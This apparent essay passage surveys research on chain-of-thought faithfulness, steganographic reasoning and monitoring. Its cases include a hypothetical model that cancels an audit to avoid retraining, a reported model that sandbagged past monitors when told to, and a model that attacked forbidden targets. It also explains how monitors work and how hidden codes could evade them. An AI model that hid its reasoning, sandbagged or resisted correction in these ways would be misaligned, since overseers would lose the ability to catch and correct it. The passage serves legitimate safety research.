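It is harder to tell whether a model has already developed a code, because nobody knows what the code would look like. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rewording the written reasoning barely changed an ordinary model's accuracy, but that model had not been through the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been through that training.

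He couldn't reword the model's reasoning as it wrote, because in a preliminary trial, asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 7%, even without rewording. Instead, he had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 of the model's correct solutions to math problems. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the wording had carried part of the reasoning, the second copy should have done worse.

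The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. A copy that learned to answer with no reasoning did poorly, and so did one that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

Rewording may have preserved part of a code, so Roger gave a rough estimate in the comments of how large its effect could be. He judged that rewording had broken at least 20% of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. If so, hidden information could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points, whereas removing the reasoning altogether caused a drop of more than 50 points. He said a 5-point gap in a future model would worry him a great deal.

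Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, criticize this kind of test on two grounds. Some codes survive rewording, and the base model might fail to learn the code from the originals, in which case both copies would do equally badly. Roger had an answer to the second point. The copy trained on the originals performed nearly as well as the model that wrote them, so an unlearned code could explain only a small difference in performance. His result is decent evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not depend on a code for mathematics, but it doesn't rule out a code that the model used rarely or for something else.

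Anwar and colleagues propose to look at what the text allows a model to do. They compare the model under suspicion, which they call the Receiver, with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, which they call the Sentinel. Each attempts a task with and without the suspect reasoning. If the reasoning improves the Receiver's score by R and the Sentinel's by S, the normalized *steganographic gap* is:

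Gap = 1 − S ÷ R

In one test, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. The reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 points. It raised the accuracy of a Sentinel that knew half the codewords by 37 points, so the gap was 1 − 37 ÷ 52 = 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the codewords, and about zero when the same model played both roles.

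This approach doesn't require anyone to know what normal reasoning looks like, and it can detect a code that leaves no statistical trace in the text. Developers can also train models to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it too, which nearly eliminated the gap without reducing the reasoning's value to the Receiver.

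The measure can miss a hidden reason for a decision, which matters for the 2022 proposal. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications negatively for English applicants and positively for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality, and then to decide each application from its summary. The gap was not above zero, because the untrained model could predict the decisions from the summaries as well as the trained model could. This is the right result under the researchers' definition, since any capable reader can detect the tone. But the summaries did not help the trained model identify the applicant's nationality, so the improper reason for the decisions remained hidden.

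An auditor has to choose the task in advance, and the result depends on that choice. In another experiment, encoding the words of a text but not its numbers hardly affected a Sentinel's ability to solve the maths problem, but stopped it from finding remarks about being under evaluation. The method also assumes that a hidden message affects behaviour during the test, so it would miss a note that a model left for later use. So far the researchers have tried it only on codes and disguises they created themselves.

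### Sending a message and reasoning in hidden form

A model that can hide a fact it has just read may be unable to do hidden calculations. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested both abilities and found that models normally could not hide even short messages without a monitor noticing. The models succeeded when they could agree on a code and had space to work that the monitor could not see. They could also do some basic reasoning in encoded form, but they could rarely disguise it as an ordinary answer to another task.

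In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues measured how hard these abilities are to learn. They compared hidden messages, in which the model conceals values from the prompt, with reasoning in a code that anybody would notice but nobody could read. They then tested the combination that an overseer has most reason to fear, in which the model calculates step by step inside text that looks like an answer to another question. The researchers turned off the models' usual chain of thought and had them write all of this in their answers.

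After receiving instructions and worked examples, several of eight leading models could hide a message accurately without arousing the monitor's suspicion. When they also had to calculate the values, essentially none could do so both accurately and inconspicuously. They usually recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. They probably worked out those first values without using the text and could not work out any more that way.

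Reinforcement learning gave a similar result on a 35-billion-parameter model that had to track a two-way switch over five steps. The model learned the obvious code almost at once and learned to hide messages in about a hundred training steps. After 760 training steps on hidden reasoning, only 69% of its hidden values were correct, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also trained six models directly on correct examples, so the models didn't have to discover the method themselves. One task was to keep a running sum, and the other was a shell game in which the model follows a ball as someone rearranges five cups. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

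| Model | Hidden message, running sum | Hidden reasoning, running sum | Hidden message, shell game | Hidden reasoning, shell game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
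| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models that learned hidden reasoning took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps to learn it as to learn to hide a message. Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is harder because the model must read its previous hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it, and continue a sensible text about something else, all in a single pass. They did not test this explanation.

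These results are more reassuring for Lanham's overseer about long hidden plans than about simple signals. If the budget model recognises a threat while reading about a job and marks it by using one word rather than another, it is sending itself a simple message, which models easily learn to do.

Hidden reasoning did become easy on one kind of task, in which the models had to try several ways of packing a bag with items of different weights and values, and report the best. It doesn't much matter which packings they try, so they could use those choices to store the hidden calculation without disturbing the rest of the answer. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage this from instructions and examples alone. It kept a hidden record over 24 steps without an error and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The 35-billion-parameter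 model learned to do the same over nine steps after about 20 training steps of reinforcement learning.

During those 20 steps, the researchers rewarded every correct hidden value, which ordinary training would not do. When they rewarded only the final answer, the smaller model stayed at chance, but a model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% within 30 steps. Its prompt described the code, but it learned to use the code for its calculations without any reward for doing so.

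Schulz and colleagues note that AI agents make many similarly arbitrary choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program, and recommend that monitors pay special attention to these choices. They could not afford to train the most capable models, so they tested those only with instructions and examples. In each of their setups, the more capable model was the one that learned to reason in hidden form.

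## Building models that depend on their written reasoning

The second task in Lanham's proposal was to create models that pass the tests of authenticity. In August 2022 she had two rough ideas for making a model depend more on its written reasoning. One was to give it fewer layers, and the other was to train it against a second network that tries to read the answer early. Ought instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and controlling what it sees at each step.

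### Fewer layers

Lanham thought the most straightforward approach was to give the model fewer parameters, possibly by removing layers. Each layer allows one serial step per token, so a model with fewer layers has to write something down sooner. If a problem takes 400 serial steps, a model with 100 layers could solve it in four passes and write only three intermediate results. A model with 20 layers would need at least 20 passes and 19 intermediate results, which gives an overseer much more to read.

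She also thought a shallower model might be less able to anticipate and evade tests of its reasoning. She hoped, without evidence, that longer written reasoning would make up for the missing layers. If it didn't, the model would perform worse than its rivals, and she conceded that this approach alone would not be competitive.

The tests she and her colleagues ran in 2023 offer some support, since a 13-billion-parameter model usually relied on its written reasoning more than a 175-billion-parameter one. But removing layers does little when a decision needs few steps, so a model with 20 layers might still decide to cancel the audit before it writes anything.

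*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that small models with long written reasoning are unlikely to succeed because training them takes so much computing power. Improving a model through reinforcement learning takes far more computing power than improving it through initial training on text, so a small model that writes everything down would need much more to train than a larger model of similar ability. A model can also do some work, such as recalling a fact, much more efficiently inside the network than in writing.

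One proposal keeps all the layers but lets the model stop early on easy tokens. If the model ran every layer on those tokens, it could use the spare layers to prepare a later answer without writing about it. A small component after every fifth layer determines, with a learned probability, whether to stop there. If the model stops at layer 15, it chooses its token from that layer's output, and the later layers change nothing. Training first teaches the model to stop where its prediction is already close to the one it would have made after the last layer. A later stage, still in development, rewards correct answers and penalizes the average number of layers used.

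The researchers tried the first stage on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 50 school math problems. At their preferred setting, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens but skipped only 6.4% of the layers, fewer than two per token, because most stops came near the last layer. GPT-5 rated the coherence of the output at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4% of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1.

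The stopping mechanism works, but it has removed very little hidden computation so far. Karthik and colleagues have not yet tested whether the answers depend more on the text. They warn that the model might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning to get more passes.

### An adversary that looks for the answer early

Lanham's other idea adapts a method from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), which trains a network to keep a chosen piece of information out of its internal numbers. In her version, that information is the answer to the question:

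1. The model reads a question and starts to write its reasoning.
2. Partway through, a second network, the *adversary*, receives the model's internal numbers and tries to predict the final answer.
3. Training makes the adversary better at predicting the answer.
4. Training also changes the model so that it still answers correctly but the adversary fails.

If this worked perfectly, the model would have to work out its answer from the steps it had written, so it couldn't settle on an answer at the start and then write a justification.

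Lanham gave no formula, but a simple version shows the difficulty of balancing the two goals. Let a be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, b the probability the adversary gives to the same answer, and λ a weight chosen by the developers. Training would then try to lower this quantity:

Loss = −ln a + λ × ln b

For a yes-or-no question with λ = 0.5, the loss is about 0.026 if the model and the adversary both give the correct answer a probability of 95%. If the model instead hides the answer so well that the adversary can only guess, but the model's own probability of answering correctly falls to 70%, the loss drops to about 0.010. Training would therefore favor the less accurate model. A smaller λ would protect accuracy but put less pressure on the model to delay its answer.

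The adversary and the model also have to be about evenly matched. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* explains that an adversary that is too strong or too weak gives the other network little useful guidance. Its suggested remedies include pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy exceeds, say, 90%. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) adds that a stronger adversary may still find information that a weaker one missed. A model could therefore learn to store its early answer in a form that this particular adversary can't read, which would leave the overseer worse off than before.

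Easy questions are a further problem because the model's activations contain the question, and a capable adversary could work out the answer from them even if the model had not. The model could defeat the adversary only by losing information it needs.

Lanham called the idea "far from a complete solution" for many reasons, including the choice of training data. A model that learns to delay its answers to math problems might still reach an early decision about an audit. The probes that Cox and colleagues used in 2026 work much like her adversary, and they often predicted an answer before the model had written anything. But Cox and colleagues did not train the models to defeat the probes. After such training, a probe's failure to predict an answer would be much weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

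### Isolated steps

Ought published its own plan, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, in April 2022, four months before Lanham's post. It describes a spectrum of AI systems. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. Ought called dividing a long task into short, separately meaningful ones *factored cognition*.

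Its example was a person deciding whether to take iron supplements:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron and the hoped-for benefit.
2. Search for relevant papers.
3. For each paper, ask whether it studied a similar question in similar people, whether it is a randomized trial or combines such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard any paper for which an answer is no.
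5. Summarize the papers that remain. If there are none, relax the question and search again.

In its comment on Lanham's post, Ought said that the steps should not share the larger context. The model that checks whether a trial was randomized might receive the description of the trial's methods, but not the user's remark that she hopes iron will cure her tiredness. Without that remark, the model can't tailor its answer to her hopes.

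Ought saw this as a way to enforce completeness and causal responsibility. The model that writes the summary receives only the text produced by the earlier steps, so those steps can't pass on a consideration that was left out of the text. The written answers also directly affect the result. If someone changes "randomized" from yes to no, the paper is left out of the summary.

The same approach could help with the budget model. One step could look up what each job costs, and another could check whether it duplicates other work. The step that makes the decision would then see only this:

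| Job | Cost | Duplicates other work? |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | No |
| B | $500 | Yes |
| C | $450 | No |

It would have no information identifying job C as the audit, so it couldn't cancel the job to avoid retraining. It also couldn't keep the job on the grounds that audits are important, unless someone had added a column for importance.

Isolation controls only what passes between the steps. The summary model's output may still reflect what it learned about iron in training, and a step that checks for duplicated work could wrongly flag the audit. Some person or model also has to see the whole question to divide it up, as the selection module does in selection-inference.

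Ought also wanted to avoid *end-to-end* training, which adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final result. Lanham's post left that option open. If one network turned a question into a web search, a second picked out relevant passages and a third wrote the answer, Ought would train each network on human examples of its own job. End-to-end training would instead reward any search that led to a highly rated answer, even if the search made no sense by itself. Ought expected this to make the parts lose their separate meanings.

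### A test of question decomposition

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, including Lanham, tested whether isolation helps. They used an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and asked it 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With *factored decomposition*, the model split this into two subquestions about when each band formed. It answered each one in a separate context, without the original question, and got 1996 and 2004. It then received the original question with these two dates and answered yes. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with *chain-of-thought decomposition*, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text.

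| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when the examples' answer is always (A) | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

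Writing subquestions made the answers much more sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning, even when the model didn't answer each subquestion in a separate context. Separate contexts made the larger difference when a user suggested a wrong answer. Chain-of-thought decomposition, which uses subquestions without separate contexts, did worse on that test than ordinary chain of thought, so the question-and-answer format alone didn't protect against the user's suggestion.

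Even the isolated version lost 9.2 points, probably because its first and last stages still received the original question, including the user's suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected that the model might ignore subanswers that didn't fit its bias when it combined them.

The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that, and factored decomposition added only 2.1, so isolation removed 4.2 points, or two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and then repeated them instead of fixing them.

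These results support Ought's claim about causal responsibility better than its claim about completeness. The model relied more on what it had written, although a model that accepts an inserted mistake is also easier to mislead. The bias tests used influences the researchers had chosen. The researchers also tested only one model, mostly on questions that break down easily into facts, so the trade-off might differ for a task like planning a project.

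### The 2022 dispute over performance

Several people doubted that authentic reasoners could keep up with mainstream models. One commenter on her post described a "legibility penalty", meaning that many decisions are easier to make than to explain. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and struggle to say how. A model allowed to use only what it can put into words has to give up this kind of judgment or spend a long time justifying it. The commenter made an exception for mathematical proofs and programming, where people can trust a result even if it began as a hunch.

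The commenter also expected that imitating human text would limit what a model wrote. Few people are experts in two distant fields, so a model might not combine its knowledge of both in a single chain of reasoning. Someone replied that a model could write a debate between an economist and a historian. The commenter answered that the model would then combine their ideas only as well as two such people would, and that people are poor at using each other's knowledge.

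The person who suggested the debate agreed that performance was the main concern. They said developers had long been moving towards end-to-end training and internal representations that people can't read. They thought readable components could give the best systems a small advantage for a while, but a bigger end-to-end model would win in the long run. Ought had made a similar observation when discussing its own plan, noting that end-to-end systems had replaced earlier structured systems in computer vision and language processing. But Ought considered the outcome "up in the air" for future tasks.

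The same reply offered some hope, since progress in readable fields such as mathematics and programming might be enough for AI to transform the economy now that so much work happens online. A system that controls a nuclear fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain every adjustment in English, but AI had not been succeeding at physical control anyway.

By the time of her podcast interview, after she had joined Anthropic, Lanham was more worried that developers might find a way to let models use more computation on harder problems without producing readable text. She still wanted a few people to bet on chain of thought, because it was already in use, and that was better evidence for its future than anyone had for any particular replacement.

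### What reasoning models changed

From 2024, leading developers trained models to write long reasoning before answering. According to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, they did this purely to improve capability, and it happened to be very good for safety. Sheffield and colleagues also report that developers have increased computation by having models write more reasoning.

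The sceptics were right about end-to-end training. Reasoning models learn largely from whether their final answers are correct, and they write in one continuous context, without the isolated steps that Ought wanted. But they also expected readable intermediate steps to fall behind, whereas those steps were a main source of progress for at least two years after 2024. The prediction about a legibility penalty was partly right. Karthik and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning helps less with tasks such as recalling facts, even though it makes the output much longer.

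This was a mixed outcome for Lanham's proposal. The strongest models reasoned in text by default, so nobody had to persuade developers to accept weaker ones. But developers had chosen these models for their answers, which didn't require the reasoning to be authentic.

### Reasoning without text

The alternative Lanham feared now exists in several forms. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a looped model that can think for longer without writing more, because developers can choose how many times it repeats its layers when they run it. Unlike approaches based on chain of thought, the method needs no specialized training data.

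*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats text diffusion models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, as another family that does part of its reasoning in internal numbers. The paper leaves open whether the leading models will fundamentally shift away from text.

Developers might try latent reasoning because it lets a model carry more information from one step to the next. As Astral Codex Ten explains, an ordinary model must reduce the result of about 100 layers of work to one word before it can continue. With latent reasoning, it can keep thousands of values instead. Researchers also call this *neuralese*, and nobody can yet read it reliably.

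In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used repeated layers in GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). According to Fortune, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

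How much this matters depends on how many times the model repeats its layers. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, argues that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making the model larger.

That comparison is fair for two repetitions, but it is less reassuring about where the technique could lead, because a developer can add repetitions without adding new layers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through repetition would match years of growth under the existing approach. They also find the design of Kimi-K3, an open model, somewhat concerning because it gets much more depth out of each layer than a standard model does.

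A LessWrong user tested OpenAI's models by asking for the final value of a variable in short programs, without any written reasoning. Astra's limit, at a 50% success rate, was roughly four times that of the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. This is surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, as Pachocki says. The tester acknowledged that the result proves nothing by itself. Better training could also help a model use the layers it has.

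OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor chain of thought is a core research goal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that the hidden depth is limited but still calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until interpretability tools offer similar insight. The recommendation applies "all else equal", and the Forum says other considerations may override it. A developer that could greatly improve performance with neuralese would still have to decide how much of that gain to give up.

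## Reading the reasoning and blocking bad plans

Lanham's third task assumes that developers already have a model whose written reasoning they can trust. An automated overseer would scan that reasoning before each action. If it found something the developers reject, it would block the action and raise an alarm.

### An overseer in front of every action

Lanham wanted the overseer to look for convergent instrumental goals, deception and non-myopic planning. In the budget example, "the audit could get me retrained" would be a sign of an instrumental goal, and "I'll call the audit a duplicate so that nobody asks" would be a sign of deception. Non-myopic planning is harder to filter because a lot of useful work involves it. A model is planning ahead whether it cancels a report tonight to leave money for next month's payroll or cancels the audit to have more control next month. The overseer has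 to judge the plan's purpose and can't just check for suspicious words.

Later experience with programming supports Lanham's view that the overseer could be simpler than the model. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that people can't realistically review 10,000 lines of code by a better programmer, but a model that is about to cheat often writes "Let's hack", and a second model only has to understand that sentence to flag it. A weaker overseer is also cheaper to run on every action, and one commenter on her post thought smaller models were less likely to seek power.

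A filter can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the budget model makes 10,000 decisions a month, ten of them from bad plans. An overseer that catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions would raise about 109 alarms, nine of them real. A staff member could check that many alarms in a month, but couldn't check all 10,000 decisions.

Korbak and colleagues add that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again. But trying again is risky if the alarm was correct. If the model keeps returning to the same bad plan and writes down its motive nine times out of ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of getting through. Over three attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Raising an alarm at the first blocked action, as Lanham proposed, avoids this problem if someone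 investigates before the model tries again.

### A catastrophe that nobody planned

Wentworth's objection applied to every plan that relies on an overseer. He used the analogy that advanced AI is to humans as humans are to other species, and asked how people drive species to extinction. People hunt some species to extinction, but he guessed that in more than 99% of cases they change the species' environment, for instance by cutting down a forest or spraying DDT, and make no particular effort to keep the species alive.

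If AI follows the same pattern, it will carry out some huge project, such as making self-replicating machines or vast amounts of computing hardware, and people will die as a side effect. The AI might never think about killing people, or about people at all. An overseer could read all of its reasoning, rightly trust it, and still find nothing to reject. To recognize the danger, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan by itself.

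The budget model could fail like this on a small scale. Suppose it is $80 over the limit one night and cancels the $100 backup, because that is the smallest cut that covers the excess. Its reasoning is honest and contains no bad motive. Then a disk fails, and the company loses a week of orders. An overseer looking for deception and power-seeking would have allowed the command, because it would have had to understand what backups are for to see a reason to stop it.

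Wentworth accepted that making the AI consider whether its plan will kill many people might help prevent deaths. But there are countless other ways to destroy things people value, and nobody will think to ask about all of them in advance. Reading the reasoning won't reveal the missing questions either, because the AI isn't thinking about them.

Lanham replied that such failures lay outside her target, which concedes the point. An overseer's approval would show only that the motives behind a plan had passed a test, and the plan could still be terrible.

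### Would more overseers help?

Another commenter wanted the filter to catch side effects too, and suggested using many models as overseers, some smaller than the model they oversee. The overseers would be trained or prompted in different ways, and they would also have to reason in text. The commenter asked Wentworth why such a group couldn't help work out which questions to ask.

Wentworth answered that asking an AI which questions matter is much the same as asking it what people should do. He said this depends mainly on values, so the AI's answer is useful only if someone has already solved the alignment problem for that AI. He referred the commenter to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's research programme.

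The commenter's main worry was that the overseers might coordinate with the model they were supposed to watch. The models might exchange hidden messages, although it wasn't clear how separately trained models would agree on a code. Or they might coordinate in plain text and rely on there being too much of it for people to read, but smaller models could then search it for signs of a conspiracy.

Wentworth thought other items on the list were more important. Human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so training on their ratings favors answers that exploit those errors. People also can't inspect a very capable AI's output and tell whether the consequences will be good, and Wentworth thought the same was true of its thoughts. He concluded that developers have no reliable training signal for good answers. (Yudkowsky's warning about training against the thoughts an overseer can read was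 also among the items he cited.)

Training an AI to imitate people avoids the need for such a signal, but Wentworth expected its work to be only about as good as what those people could have worked out with a little more time. His example was asking a future GPT-6 to write "John Wentworth's Solution To The Alignment Problem", dated 2035. The model would be much more likely to succeed if he already had most of the pieces of a solution.

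This is a strong argument against relying on AI to decide what is good, but filtering is easier because it only requires recognising some bad plans, not finding the best one. People can agree that deleting the only copy of a company's records is bad without agreeing on what an ideal future looks like, so a group of overseers could plausibly catch familiar kinds of side effects.

For unfamiliar kinds of harmful plans, I think Wentworth's objection holds, because overseers that learned from the same human judgments will tend to miss the same plans. If five overseers each miss 30% of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only 0.24% of the plans. If they all miss the same plans, the five together still miss 30%. This problem doesn't depend on the coordination the commenter worried about, since overseers can all miss the same danger without coordinating.

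Another commenter suggested training the AI on many situations where it should consider human welfare, and expected it to learn to care about people in general. Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. The commenter replied that written reasoning was a good way to influence how the AI thinks, not just what it does. That may be true, but using it this way depends on training the reasoning, which Lanham was wary of.

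### The case for monitoring in 2025

By 2025, researchers at competing companies supported something close to Lanham's filter. Korbak and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, call it *chain-of-thought monitoring*. Developers could block a suspicious response, replace it with a safer one, or examine it more closely.

Korbak and colleagues give a reason for optimism that Lanham didn't have in 2022. An ordinary model prompted to reason has been trained to look helpful and harmless in what it writes. Training for reasoning models mostly rewards the final result and doesn't directly score the reasoning, so the reasoning may show an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. They cite models that wrote "Let's sabotage", or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

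Monitoring a model's reasoning may also reveal an unwanted goal before the model acts on it, or show that the model has realised it is being tested. Developers can use the reasoning to find ordinary faults in their tests too, such as a software bug that made a model fail.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues say that researchers sometimes overstate the problem unfaithful reasoning poses for this kind of oversight, because they focus too much on tasks that models can do without written reasoning. This fits the finding by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. However, Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has to write some of its reasoning could still write only the harmless part and leave the incriminating part unwritten.

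They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think this is likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. But as people give AI systems more important jobs, a simple action could do more damage. Wentworth raises a different objection, that an overseer may read the whole plan in the text and still not see why it is dangerous.

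Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could end it, and future models may learn to hide their reasoning if they detect monitoring. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, developers might return to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues also warn against treating a harmless-looking chain of thought as strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

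### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI has adopted much of this advice. It describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, in which monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. The evaluations are of the three kinds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. In some programming tasks, for example, the monitor has to tell whether the model cheated.

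The score, called *g-mean²*, is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the cases at random scores about 0.25.

Each monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. This comparison matters to Lanham's argument because she expected an overseer to learn more from the reasoning than from the output. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that saw the reasoning again did much better than those that saw only the actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

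### Can a model control what it writes?

A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch a model trying to deceive it. OpenAI therefore also measures *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. For example, OpenAI might ask a model to solve a science problem while reasoning only in lowercase letters. The instruction is harmless, but a model that can't follow it would probably also struggle to conceal a plan.

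The results in March 2026 were encouraging. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, no current leading model followed the instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Some models noticed they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI probably didn't count as current because it was a year old. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made models less controllable, and reinforcement learning reduced one model's score by more than a factor of ten.

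OpenAI wrote at the time that it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low. Six months later, controllability had risen sharply in GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar increase with its own test, and also found a large improvement in what the model could do without writing any reasoning.

| Measure, from the system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
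|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems with no written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon is the length of problem the model can solve about half the time. The Institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. Like earlier models, Astra also had less control over long stretches of reasoning.

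OpenAI is still investigating the cause. In Astra, unlike earlier models, controllability increased during reinforcement learning, so the March finding that this training reduces controllability does not always hold. The company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalize the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the change in Astra's design wasn't responsible. The increase was correlated with Astra's improved ability to work without written reasoning. This is a problem for oversight because a model that relies less on its written reasoning has more freedom in what it writes there.

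### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol even when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer. It remained in a few environments because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the planted influence had changed. Earlier hint studies found the same kind of omission.

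Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this reflected a real improvement in Astra, which more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced it. But in one environment, the monitor did better only because Astra was worse at disguising a forbidden action that both models took. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

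OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their reasoning in adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. The clearest failure involved *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions without getting caught, a monitor of its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. If Astra tried this secretly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

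Sabotage was easier to detect. A sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt, although OpenAI's working system didn't always treat a successful attempt as urgent enough to page the security team. Astra also couldn't hide the reasoning it needed to solve difficult maths problems secretly while doing other work. A monitor looking for the maths always caught it. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. That still includes deliberate mistakes on a test, and would include a simple decision like cancelling the audit.

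Bensinger (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra is more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally. That claim is stronger than most of OpenAI's evidence, which concerns what Astra can do when instructed. But in at least one test, which instructed Astra to attack a computer system, telling it about the monitor made its reasoning less revealing, even though nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

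The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it would. In a separate test, the Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulation. Astra often reasoned in writing about which targets it was allowed to attack, and sometimes attacked others anyway. In those cases, its reasoning would have given an overseer useful warning.

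OpenAI released Astra because its evaluations suggested that the model was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's own programming tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. I would treat this comparison with some caution, because fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but the monitor saw the models' actions, so this needn't explain the difference.

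OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds other ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. One company's promise may not be enough. According to Fortune, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other developers might go further than OpenAI in making reasoning hard to read.

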